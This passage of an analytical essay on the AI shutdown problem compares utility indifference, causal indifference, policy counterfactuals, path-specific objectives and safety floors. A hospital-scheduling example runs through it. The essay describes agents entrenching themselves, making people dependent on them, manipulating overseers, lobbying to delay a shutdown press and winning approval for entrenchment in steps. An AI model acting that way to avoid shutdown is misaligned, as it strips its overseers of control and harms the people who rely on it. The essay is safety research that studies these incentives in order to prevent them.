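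The compensation could instead include what the robot would have gained from the bypass. But if the robot is exactly indifferent between the two routes, its choice is undefined. If the human broke ties, the robot would defer to her whenever it could shut down, because it would always be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative. The paper concludes that this would defeat the purpose of giving the robot autonomy.

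Holtman's correction has the same limit. It compensates the agent when the button is pressed, but doesn't remove any advantage the agent gets from reaching a situation where the button can't be pressed. Suppose the hospital board can press the button only after its annual investigation, which takes up some of the agent's time and lowers task utility by 0.1. If the agent ran the operating theatres so tightly that the hospital could not interrupt it for an investigation, it would gain that 0.1. The hospital's dependence on the agent would then remove the board's opportunity to decide whether to press the button, as well as its willingness to press it.

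The correction also depends on what would happen if the agent ignored a press. It gives the agent the utility it could have obtained by carrying on from the state just after people press the button, but those people might intervene if it carried on. Holtman's results do not test this because his simulated public does nothing more after the press. His proof shows that the agent is indifferent between accepting a press and ignoring one, which is the same as being indifferent to the press itself only if ignoring it has no consequences.

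In the earlier hospital figures, a press is unrelated to how well the scheduling is going. Suppose the board would cut the power to an agent that ignored the button, and that such an agent would lose a fifth of its task utility as a result. The real agent obeys, but a press now leaves it with 80 instead of the 100 it would have had without one. Leaving the human office alone is worth 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 80 = 94, while heavy entrenchment is worth 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 76 = 94.05.

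The agent again has a slight incentive to entrench itself. If cutting the power would stop it completely, the totals would be 70 and 90.25, the same as for an agent with no compensation. The forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a related incentive in a causal version of the method, where the agent has reason to manipulate people who would resort to bombs if the button failed.

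## Whether ignoring one's influence on the press changes the answer

The versions of utility indifference discussed so far compensate the agent for being shut down. Another approach omits the compensation and has the agent plan for both a press and no press, as if its actions could not affect which occurs. Carey and Everitt call this causal indifference and trace it to Jessica Taylor's 2016 forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Designers can use it to give an agent a reason to limit the burden shutdown places on humans, which the 2015 compensation cannot do. But they have to build that reason into the shutdown utility themselves, and the method has other problems.

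### Planning for both cases

A causally indifferent agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

The do() notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, stands for an intervention. To calculate the first part, the agent removes whatever normally determines the button's state from its model of the world and sets the button to "unpressed". Earlier events stay as they were, and later events follow from the new setting. The 2015 compensation term instead uses ordinary conditional expectations, which leave the model intact and discard every history that contains a press.

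The difference matters when the button's state is evidence about something else. In the coin example, the agent gained under the 2015 formula by building the arm. An intervention sets the button to unpressed however the coin lands, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Building the arm is then worth no more than watching the toss, and the agent has no reason to manage the news.

Taylor gets the same effect with a hidden three-sided die. If it lands on the first side, which is very unlikely, an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down. If it lands on the second, which is equally unlikely, the mechanism pushes the button down. If it lands on the third, the button works normally. The agent's utility is U_N if the mechanism blocks the button, U_S if the mechanism presses it, and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions can therefore affect its utility only when the mechanism controls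 the button. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in those cases, so the agent does neither.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, human staff check the age of 1% of customers, and this check takes the place of a die roll. The robot's reward for serving drinks counts only those customers. The staff correct any wrong wristband they find, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra ones, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

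In the hospital example, assume again that a proper shutdown is worth 0. Leaving the human office alone then scores 100, and heavy entrenchment scores 95. Neither score depends on the probability of a press, so the agent would not give up any task utility to lower it. Causal indifference and exact compensation give the same result here.

### Why the agent prepares for a press

Compensation and causal indifference give an agent different incentives to prepare for shutdown. The compensated agent in the construction example left its machines unstoppable because a worse shutdown raised its compensation. Causal indifference adds the shutdown utility, U_S, to the agent's score instead of subtracting it. If making the machines stoppable lowers task utility by 0.01 and raises U_S by 1,000, the agent's score rises by 999.99, so it makes them stoppable. Carey and Everitt conclude that causally indifferent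 agents refrain from building subagents that cannot be shut down.

The agent prepares in this way even if it is certain that nobody will press the button. The formula always gives equal weight to the cases with and without a press, so the agent prepares as though the chance of a press were 50%.

Taylor expects such an agent to acquire resources before someone might press the button, and to put off important decisions until afterwards. Resources are useful for either goal, and by waiting, the agent learns which goal it will have. These habits affect dependence in opposite ways. An agent that waits for the board's decision before closing the scheduling office keeps the disruption from a shutdown small in the meantime, while one that takes control of records and staff in advance may make it large. Waiting also helps less if the board can press the button in any year, since its decision is then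 never final.

### What the shutdown utility has to count

The agent prepares only for what U_S measures. Carey and Everitt's shutdown utility only deducts k points for a failure to shut down, so a shutdown that costs the hospital 60 operations scores the same as one that costs 10. With this U_S, the agent lets the schedulers' skills lapse to gain one point of task utility. On the earlier sliding scale of entrenchment, it chooses e = 2, as the compensated agent did.

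Now let U_S also deduct w points for each operation that the hospital loses in a shutdown. Compensation cancelled any such deduction, but here it affects the agent's first action. Consider two decisions:

- Keeping the schedulers in practice lowers task utility by 1 and cuts the shutdown cost from 60 operations to 10. The agent does this if 50w is more than 1, so w has to exceed 0.02.
- Merging the hospital's theatre, records and staffing systems raises task utility by 4 and adds 50 operations to the shutdown cost. The agent forgoes this only if 50w is more than 4, so w has to exceed 0.08.

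| Policy | Task utility | Operations lost in a shutdown | Score at w = 0.01 | Score at w = 0.05 | Score at w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the fallback, no merger | 99 | 10 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 98 |
| Let the fallback lapse, no merger | 100 | 60 | 99.4 | 97 | 94 |
| Keep the fallback and merge | 103 | 60 | 102.4 | 100 | 97 |
| Let the fallback lapse and merge | 104 | 110 | 102.9 | 98.5 | 93 |

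At w = 0.05, the agent trains the schedulers but still merges the systems. The hospital would lose 60 operations in a shutdown, the same number as if the agent had neglected the schedulers and merged nothing. A small weight is enough to stop neglect that takes little effort to avoid, but preventing dependence that helps the task requires a weight in proportion to its usefulness. On the sliding scale, the agent chooses e = 2 − 5w, so entrenchment shrinks as w rises and disappears only at w = 0.4.

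Choosing w is awkward because the right value depends on how often the board presses. Suppose the board values an operation at 0.2 points of task utility. If it presses in 30% of years, the odds of a press are 0.3 to 0.7, and w should be 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.09. If it presses in 1% of years, w should be about 0.002, and the schedulers' practice would be a waste.

The obvious repair is to weight the two cases by the real probability of a press. Taylor set out a rule of this kind, which Chris Olah had thought of, in *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The agent works out how likely a press is under the action a that it intends to take. It holds that probability fixed while it compares a with every alternative a′, using the score

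P(no press; a) × E[U_N | do(a′), do(no press)] + P(press; a) × E[U_S | do(a′), do(press)].

Action a is acceptable if no alternative scores higher. Sometimes no single action meets this condition, but Taylor shows that some random mixture of actions always does.

In the hospital, this rule can justify letting staff become dependent on the agent, because that dependence makes a shutdown unlikely. Suppose w = 0.1 and the board weighs the harm of a shutdown, so it presses with probability 0.30 if the schedulers stay in practice and 0.05 if they do not. An agent that intends to keep them in practice would gain 0.70 by letting their skills lapse but lose 0.30 × 50 × 0.1 = 1.5, so it keeps to its plan. An agent that intends to let their skills lapse expects the board to press only rarely, so training them would save just 0.05 × 50 × 0.1 = 0.25 and lose 0.95. It also keeps to its plan. The rule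 accepts both plans and gives the agent no reason to prefer keeping the schedulers in practice.

Readers of Taylor's post found that the agent also ignores signs that the button is about to be pressed. In one reader's example, a fair coin lands, the AI makes either a paperclip or a staple, and the button then goes down if the coin landed heads. The AI scores for a paperclip if the button goes down and for a staple if it does not. It ought to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, but it always makes whichever object scores more, because the coin is not evidence about a button set by intervention. Another reader replied that this was the intended behaviour, since the coin matters only through the button. This is a drawback for the hospital, because an agent that saw the board interviewing replacement schedulers would have no more reason than before to start handing over its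 work.

### What Proposition 17 assumes

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 17 gives two conditions under which causal indifference produces an agent that meets their three requirements of obedience, vigilance and caution. The first is that, for every large enough k, the policies that maximise the formula are cautious and leave the human vigilant. The second is that at least one obedient policy exists.

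The proof therefore only has to establish obedience. A policy that might disobey loses k points times the probability that it disobeys a request, and Carey and Everitt make k large enough that this loss exceeds twice the task's maximum value. If that maximum is 104, k must exceed 20,800 for a policy that would disobey one request in a hundred.

Proposition 17 improves on the guarantee for utility indifference in two ways. That guarantee held only if every first action that was best for the task left the agent able to obey, while Proposition 17 needs only one policy that does. Proposition 17 also covers requests the human would never make, so a press no longer has to remain possible whatever the agent does.

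However, the proposition assumes that the agent's policy is cautious about dependence, which is what the hospital would need it to prove. If the neutral level is the hospital's original loss of 10 operations, Carey and Everitt's U_S leads the agent to a policy under which the hospital loses at least 60 operations in a shutdown. That policy is not cautious, so the first condition fails and the guarantee does not apply. A U_S with w = 0.10 would lead the agent to the policy in the table with a shutdown loss of 10, which is cautious, but the safety would then come from the designers' choice of w.

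The assumption about vigilance can also fail. In an example from Carey and Everitt's appendix, a human is equally likely to want the AI shut down or left on. She requests shutdown exactly when she wants it, unless the AI manipulates her, in which case she may not ask. Manipulation also slightly raises the AI's task reward, which is enough for an AI trained with either utility indifference or causal indifference to choose it. The AI then obeys every request it receives, but the human's average utility is −1/4, when shutdown would have given her 0. The AI gained nothing from the missing requests and manipulated her only for the sake of the task, just as the hospital agent merges the systems for the sake of the schedule.

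### People who still want to press

Taylor's more serious objection to the causal version is that the agent might psychologically manipulate people so that they do not resist when the button fails. People who try to press the button and find that it does not work might attack the AI with bombs, which would reduce U_N. The agent judges its plans partly by how U_N turns out when the mechanism blocks the button, and in some of those worlds people have just tried to press it, so the agent gains if they do not resist. Telling people never to use bombs might help in theory, but Taylor considers that solution brittle and unrealistic.

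The agent could achieve the same thing without any manipulation by making the hospital depend on it, because a board that cannot manage without the agent will not cut its power either. The board in the earlier example would cut the power to an agent that ignored a press, and the agent would lose a fifth of its task utility. When the agent imagines an unpressed button, this board still wants a shutdown as often as before. The task part of the score is then 94 for leaving the office alone and 94.05 for heavy entrenchment, the same as when compensation is calculated at the press.

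A shutdown utility that counts human losses can outweigh this incentive. Heavy entrenchment adds 50 operations to the losses from shutdown, so any weight w above 0.001 makes the agent leave the office alone. But if cutting the power would stop the agent completely, entrenchment raises the task score from 70 to 90.25, and w has to exceed 0.405, about five times the weight needed to prevent the merger. Designers would have to set w without knowing what the agent expects the board to do after a failed press.

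### The decision a board would have made

Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual makes the agent's goal depend on a hypothetical press instead of the actual one. The designers choose a default policy, and Y is the event that the board would have pressed if the agent had followed that policy from the start. The agent pursues U_S to the extent that Y is probable and U_N to the extent that it is not. Nothing the agent does can change the probability of Y.

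For the robot at the concert, the default policy is to check everybody's identification. Under that policy, customers would get a wristband if and only if they were old enough. The robot's reward for serving drinks then depends on the customer's age instead of the actual wristband, so extra wristbands no longer help it. The default would be a bad policy to follow, with an expected reward of −1 per customer, but the robot uses it only to calculate who would have had a wristband.

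The hospital agent's default could be to do the scheduling and leave the human office alone. Heavy entrenchment would then not protect the agent from shutdown. Suppose it entrenches anyway because this helps the task, and the board finds a serious fault that loses 40 operations. The real board tolerates the fault because a shutdown would lose 60. The agent works out that the board would have pressed the button if the human office had been left alone, so it shuts down. The hospital loses 20 more operations than if the agent had followed the board's actual wishes.

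The opposite error is worse. If the merged records system develops a grave fault that could never have arisen under the default, the real board presses the button and the agent carries on, because the imaginary board had no reason to press it. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is no use for giving people control in the actual world. It suits the concert example because the robot can't change a customer's age, but a board's verdict on an agent should depend on what the agent has done.

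### Effects the agent must not use

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the idea of ignoring one route of influence. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent maximises only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this effect, it gives the delicate part the value it would have had under some default action.

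They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it calculates as if the person would stay on the path even if pushed. By that calculation, pushing wouldn't clear the short path, so the agent takes the long one.

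Unlike an agent with a policy counterfactual, this agent still responds to what actually happens. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that took a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. When it did, it took the open path, and its average reward rose to 1.43.

To apply the method to the hospital, designers must decide what to treat as delicate. If they choose the board's willingness to press, the agent gains nothing by lowering it, and a U_S that counts lost operations still gives the agent a reason to keep the schedulers in practice. If they choose the number of operations a shutdown would lose, the agent calculates as if that number were 10 whatever it does. Practice then lowers its task utility by 1 and appears to save no operations, so the agent lets the schedulers'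 skills lapse however large w is.

Farquhar and colleagues also assume that the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but withstands fumbling. In their second experiment, which lacks this stability, a simulated system recommended articles to users, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific versions slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they keep showing people the same topics.

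A hospital's ability to manage without its agent is probably unstable in the same way, because the better the agent schedules, the less practice the human schedulers get.

### Bets on staying switched on

Taylor's other objection is that ignoring its influence on whether the button is pressed can lead an agent to make foolish bets. The causally indifferent agent cares only about worlds in which the hidden die determines the button's state, so it acts as if that state had nothing to do with whether anyone wanted to press the button. Someone with ordinary beliefs could offer it bets that make sense only on this assumption, and it would accept them.

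*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that part of this problem is unavoidable. The proof concerns an agent that pursues a utility function U and should be indifferent to some event, such as a press. The "weak indifference" condition requires the agent to prefer action A to action B if A has higher expected utility both when the event happens and when it does not. The "sane pure bets" condition requires the agent to prefer A if both actions make the event equally likely and A has higher expected utility overall.

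In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who makes the country he visits likely to surrender, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier's destination | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected utility |
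|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Under the betting condition, the second row ranks above the first, since the odds are the same and the expected utility is higher. Under the indifference condition, the third row ranks above the second, because it saves the courier's fee whoever wins. By the same two steps, the fourth row ranks above the third and the first above the fourth. These preferences are circular, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions. A similar case exists for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

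The post applies the result to the 2015 formula, which satisfies the indifference condition and therefore fails the betting condition. A compensated agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when somebody is very likely to press it.

Causal indifference gives every action a single score, so its preferences cannot be circular, and it too must fail one of the conditions. If U_S rewards only a proper shutdown, causal indifference fails the betting condition in the same way, because the million paperclips are lost only in a case where the agent no longer counts them. A reader of the post proposed a causal formula much like Carey and Everitt's and accepted that an agent using it must be irrational in some way.

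Some of these bets are forms of entrenchment. The same reader compared a bet against shutdown to building factories and laboratories that people would have to wind down safely after a press. The hospital agent might sign a supply contract that raises task utility by 1 while the agent stays on, but carries a cancellation fee that would make the hospital forgo 1,000 operations after a shutdown. If the board follows a fixed rule about when to press, the contract is purely a bet against shutdown. The agent with the 2015 compensation signs, whatever its U_S measures. The causally indifferent agent signs if U_S ignores the hospital's losses, and refuses if U_S gives them a weight above 0.001.

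Compensation calculated at the moment of the press, as in Holtman's correction function, appears to fail the indifference condition instead. It gives the agent the task utility it could still have achieved from that point on, which the fee would already have reduced. The agent therefore takes the fee into account and refuses a contract at bad odds. But if the hospital signed such a contract without consulting the agent, and the fee would reduce task utility from 100 to 80, a press would leave the agent 20 points worse off, giving it a reason to make the board less willing to press. The causally indifferent agent would have no such reason, because it never counts the fee when it imagines an unpressed button.

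## What would have to be added to keep shutdown cheap

The 2015 compensation cancels any term for human losses that designers add to the shutdown utility. Causal indifference lets such a term count, but its weight is hard to choose. Designers can instead make limiting the human losses from shutdown part of the task utility. The compensation is based on the task utility, so it preserves that aim.

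### A floor under the value of shutdown

Holtman took this route after his factory agent had let its means of building electric cars break down in order to build one more petrol car. He added a penalty, g_c, to the reward that applies before the press:

g_c(x) = −10,000 if V(R_S, x) < 5, and 0 otherwise.

V(R_S, x) is again what an agent maximising the after-press reward, R_S, would expect to collect from x onwards. The floor of 5 is low, since a single step of electric production earns 10. The penalty therefore applies only when the agent could achieve almost nothing after a press.

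With this penalty, the agent never lobbied. It gave up one car in the third time step to save its equipment, accepted the button press after the sixth, and built electric cars for the rest of the factory's life. When it could build a second assembly line, it chose one that obeyed a stop signal, although without the penalty it had been indifferent to whether the line obeyed.

The compensation does not cancel g_c because it includes what the agent would have earned by continuing under the old reward, which now contains the penalty. In that imagined future the equipment still breaks, and the agent loses 10,000 at every later step. It loses this amount whether or not people press the button, so the penalty gives it no reason to change when they press it.

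Suppose the hospital's U_S deducts one point for each operation lost in a shutdown, and the designers set the floor at −20. If the agent let the schedulers' skills lapse, a shutdown would lose 60 operations, so it keeps the schedulers in practice and accepts a task utility of 99 instead of 100. On the sliding scale of entrenchment, it stops at e = 1, where a shutdown would lose exactly 20 operations and task utility is 103, one point below its peak. To set a penalty on each unit of entrenchment, the designers would need to know how useful each change is. With a floor, they only need a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by going below it.

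But the agent has no reason to stay further above the floor than it has to. If the designers set the floor at −60, the agent would let the schedulers' skills lapse.

The floor also protects only what R_S measures. Holtman describes a subordinate agent that makes petrol engines but no complete cars. R_S counts only finished cars, so g_c gives the main agent no reason to make this subordinate stoppable. In the hospital, an R_S that measured only whether the agent's own processes had halted would likewise not cover the schedulers.

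Even an R_S that counts cancelled operations can understate the losses from a shutdown, because V(R_S, x) assumes a capable agent that is doing its best to carry out the shutdown. With a month of careful handover, the hospital might lose only 15 operations, which satisfies the floor. If the board had to cut the power at once because the agent was faulty, the hospital might lose 60. To protect the hospital in that case, the designers would have to calculate the floor for an abrupt stop.

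Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, compares the compensated agent to a government agency that keeps approving solar panel grants until the day the policy changes, although its staff know that the grants have failed. He calls this "bureaucratic blindness". It keeps the agency's superiors in control, but in an agent it also leads to neglected maintenance and overspecialisation. He therefore extends the penalty to many possible future goals:

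R_P(x, x′) + Σ C_i(V(R_i, x)).

Here R_P is the reward for petrol cars as the world moves from state x to x′. Each R_i is a goal that people might later give the agent, such as making paperclips, and C_i turns a low value into a penalty. People can later adjust the penalties and the rest of the task reward.

Holtman aims to keep the agent's own sensors and actuators flexible, not necessarily to protect the world around it. This limits how well the extension can prevent dependence, because V(R_i, x) measures how well the agent could pursue R_i. An agent that had taken over every record and dispersed the scheduling staff could still do well at almost any hospital task. To protect people, a floor has to be set on what the hospital can do without the agent.

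### A limit defined by human welfare

Carey and Everitt impose such a requirement directly. Their Algorithm 4 chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, E[R], among those that meet their three conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy meets all three, the algorithm is certain to return one, because its constraints restate the conditions.

Caution, which requires shutdown to leave the human at or above the neutral level on average, does stop entrenchment that serves the task. If the neutral level is the hospital's original loss of 10 operations, and nothing else changes the hospital's welfare, the agent has to stay at e = 0 however much better the schedule would be at e = 2, and the hospital gives up 4 points of task utility. A lower neutral level would let the hospital keep some of those points.

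The caution constraint applies to an average, however, so an agent can satisfy it even if shutdown would do great harm when the board most needs it. Suppose shutdown would leave the hospital 5 operations better off than the neutral level in 95% of cases, and 95 operations worse off in the 5% where the agent has a serious fault. The average is zero, so the agent passes. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already includes any aversion to risk, so the hospital could give large losses extra weight in that function, but it would have to do so before the agent started work.

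Algorithm 4 also contains no compensation for shutdown. Unless the designers build compensation into R, the agent still gains by making a press less likely, and it will use whatever room the constraint leaves. The difference shows up on the sliding scale if the designers limit the number of operations that a shutdown may lose:

| Largest shutdown loss allowed | Entrenchment without compensation | Actual shutdown loss | Entrenchment with compensation | Actual shutdown loss |
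|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 40 | 3 | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| No limit | 4.6 | 56 | 2 | 30 |

Compensation is unnecessary for this purpose only if the limit is strict, so designers who are unsure how strict to make it have a reason to use both a limit and compensation.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. If the designers could write that function down, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. An algorithm that needs the correct utility function as an input also doesn't protect them from mistakes in specifying that function.

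They suggest impact measures as a substitute for caution. These measures favour actions with small or reversible effects and do not require exact knowledge of human values. One of them, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. It has the same weakness here as Holtman's extension. When the schedulers forget how to draw up a timetable, the agent can still draw one up, so a measure of the agent's own abilities hardly changes. Designers could measure the hospital's abilities instead, but they would have to decide which ones matter, which again requires specifying part of what people value.

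### Ranking safety above the task

A more recent design includes an impact measure in a ranking of goals. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop, gives the agent five separate utilities. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on any of the other four.

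The utility for switch access is

U_2 = −|P(switch works if the agent does nothing) − P(switch works after the agent acts)|.

Under the formula, the switch works if an order to turn off leads to a state in which the agent is off. The formula has no term for what happens to people in that state. At the heaviest level of entrenchment, the hospital's button still works perfectly, so U_2 is zero, its best possible value, however much shutdown would harm people.

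The highest-ranked utility offers some indirect protection. The agent proposes each action and waits for a human to answer "on", which lets it proceed, or "off", which shuts it down. The board would therefore hear about a plan to disperse the schedulers before the agent carried it out. But in this model the board can refuse a plan only by shutting the agent down, which becomes harder with each plan the board approves.

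On the sliding scale, the hospital expects to lose 12.9 operations a year at e = 4.6. If the agent proposed this at the start, a vigilant board would shut it down, because shutdown would lose only 10. But if the agent first proposes e = 2, the board approves, because the expected loss is 9.4. Shutdown would then lose 30, so when the agent proposes e = 4.6, the board approves that too. The board would have refused the first proposal only if it had foreseen the second. These figures leave out the benefits of a better schedule, which would make the board even more willing to approve.

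Nayebi's agent would have a reason to make both proposals if the higher-ranked utilities did not include the shutdown cost. Its choice would then depend on the task utility, and nothing in the design compensates the agent for shutdown. If shutdown is worth 0 to it, as before, its best level of entrenchment is 4.6, the same as for an ordinary maximiser.

The utility for low impact could close this gap. It averages the agent's effects on a set of auxiliary measures, comparing each with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in that step. Nayebi's examples include the chance that someone can switch the agent off within a few steps, and the designers could add the hospital's ability to run without the agent. Preserving that ability would then rank above the task, so the agent would not merge the hospital's systems even if doing so were worth 400 points instead of 4.

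This measure interferes with the agent's task and handles neglect badly. A single idle day hardly changes what the schedulers know, so the penalty for any one day is almost zero, even if their skills disappear over several years. The measure also penalises improvement as well as decline. If the schedulers' skills would fade while the agent did nothing, then training them counts as a change, and the agent loses utility by doing it. Nayebi suggests ignoring impacts below a set margin, which would interfere less with the task, but slow decline would then go unpenalised.

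Nayebi's guarantee of net benefit to humans doesn't require the agent to keep the harm from shutdown low either. It assumes Carey and Everitt's caution at the beginning, before the agent has acted, so it takes for granted that shutdown does little harm to humans at that point. He also proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so an agent can respond to every human command in a situation that is bad for the human.

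*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further and makes corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent should choose actions that are "easy to reverse and abort" and point out flaws in its own design. Such an agent might tell the board that the schedulers were losing their skills, which the compensated agent has no reason to do. The paper is a proposal for training language models, and it does not specify how much useful work an agent should give up to keep an action reversible, which is most of what the hospital needs to know.

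### Whether the toaster objection still applies

All these additions restrain an agent that would otherwise act differently, and Soares and colleagues distrust such restraints. Their toaster comparison was about penalties for deception, which leave the agent searching for deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if the designers expect the search to fail.

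The objection applies fully to Algorithm 4 if R contains no compensation. That agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown but is forbidden to entrench itself beyond a limit, so it gains from making people depend on it in any way the limit doesn't count. With exact compensation, an agent gains nothing from being needed, so one that has both compensation and g_c does not look for ways to make people need it.

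The agent still has an incentive to get the better schedule. If the merger is worth 4 points and the floor forbids it, the agent will look for a way to get those points without going below the floor. Unlike a search for ways to deceive without being detected, this search may find something the designers would welcome, such as a merged system with an open record format that human schedulers can also use.

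The agent may also find a loophole, such as training the schedulers to pass an annual test without teaching them to handle a real week of surgery. A penalty of 10,000 makes this worse because it gives the agent a strong new reason to influence whatever the designers use to measure the fallback.

How serious this is depends on how well people can measure dependence. Holtman thinks nobody can write a loophole-free measure of manipulation, whereas a penalty for breaking a vase can rely on a sensor people know how to build. Measuring dependence is more like detecting a broken vase, because a hospital can switch the agent off for a day and count the cancelled operations. The agent might plan an easy timetable for that day, but the board can choose the day at random.

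The warning against overspending still applies in full with compensation, because it concerns the size of the penalty. Suppose the schedulers' skills have a one-in-a-thousand chance of lapsing, which would raise the number of operations lost in a shutdown from 10 to 60. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the agent would give up as much as 10 points of task utility to remove that chance. If the board presses the shutdown button in 30% of years and values an operation at 0.2 points, removing that chance is worth only 0.003 points to the hospital.

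A smaller penalty reduces the waste. In the sliding-scale example, no level of entrenchment raises task utility by more than 4 points, so a penalty of 5 would be enough to enforce the strictest floor, and the agent would then give up at most 0.005 points to remove the same risk. But the designers have to know roughly how much the agent could gain from dependence to choose 5, which they didn't need to know to choose 10,000. If the agent found a reorganisation that raised task utility by 6 points, it would accept the smaller penalty and go below the floor.

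### Fallbacks that people maintain

People can also limit the disruption a shutdown causes without changing the agent's goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet still be unable to operate without it. It suggests independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues more generally that regulation needs layers that work without the agent's cooperation, including permissions that restrict what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it. The hospital's permissions might bar the agent from closing an office or retiring old software until the board has tested a replacement.

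Unlike a floor or a constraint, a fallback still allows useful dependence. The agent merges the systems and reaches e = 2, with a task utility of 104, so the hospital keeps the better schedule. If the hospital pays its own schedulers to learn the merged system, and this reduces the operations lost in a shutdown from 30 back to 10, its expected loss falls from 9.4 operations a year to 4.4. The fallback is worth having if it takes resources worth less than 5 operations a year.

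The fallback also works well with compensation. It keeps shutdown cheap, so the probability of a press stays at 0.30. An ordinary maximiser would give up about 26 points of task utility to lower that probability to 0.05, so the hospital would have to protect the fallback from the agent. A compensated agent would give up nothing to lower it, provided the fallback did not interfere with its work. If practice sessions reduced its task utility by a point, it would give up at most that point to avoid them.

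Other outside measures can bring the conflict back. Holtman simulated a public that responds to a failed button by attacking the factory and disabling its petrol production. The button always worked in the simulation, but the threat of an attack reduced the agent's compensation. The agent lobbied to delay the button press when its lobbying power was from 0.4 to 0.8, but not when it was 0.3 or lower, or 1.0 or higher.

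The hospital's board could create the same incentive by threatening to cut the power. In the earlier figures, an agent that ignored a press would lose a fifth of its task utility. The agent therefore expects 94 if the fallback keeps the probability of a press at 0.30, and 99 if the probability falls to 0.05 without it, so it would give up about 5 points to get rid of the fallback. A trained office of schedulers gives the agent something to undermine if the compensation is already too small, but it does not create this incentive by itself.

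A fallback is useful even if nobody ever decides to press the button. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers an AI whose main goal is to shut itself down, kept in a sandbox meant to prevent this. In one scenario, the sandbox holds for so long that people come to rely on the AI for many things, and then it finds a way to switch itself off. People are harmed because they depend on the AI, even though it never wanted to stay on. A hospital faces the same danger from an ordinary breakdown, and trained schedulers would help in either case.

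The main weakness of an outside fallback is that it has to keep up with the agent. Each time the agent reorganises the hospital for the sake of the schedule, the human office has more to learn, and a compensated agent has no reason to prefer a reorganisation that people could take over more easily. A modest floor in the agent's task utility could give it that reason, and the board could use regular unannounced drills to check whether the floor measured the right thing. How much this would cost a real hospital is an empirical question that simulations of car factories can't answer.

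## Whether agents that learn from reward fit the model

The hospital agent has so far had a known utility function and an accurate picture of its board. A reinforcement learning agent starts without that picture. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour those that earn more. What it learns depends partly on how often people stop it during training. Early in training, it cannot calculate exact compensation because it doesn't yet know what it would lose by stopping.

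### Learning as though interruptions never happen

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) adapted indifference to learning agents. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The designers want it to fetch boxes, but the interruptions give it more reason to stay inside. An agent might also learn to disable the shutdown button.

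Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, so that it does not appear to be part of the task. During an interruption, the agent follows a policy the designers have fixed, such as standing still, and then returns to its own. It is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as an agent that will never be interrupted again. The compensated agent plans in the same way, since it ranks its actions by what they would achieve if the shutdown button were not pressed.

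Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, the learner moves this estimate towards a target. If r is the reward it has just received, s′ the next state and γ a discount on later rewards, the targets are:

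- **Q-learning:** r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

An interruption forces the agent to take a poor action. Q-learning still values the state by the best action available there, so the interruption does not lower the state's estimated value. Sarsa values the state by the forced action, so states that tend to lead to interruptions lose value and the agent learns to avoid them.

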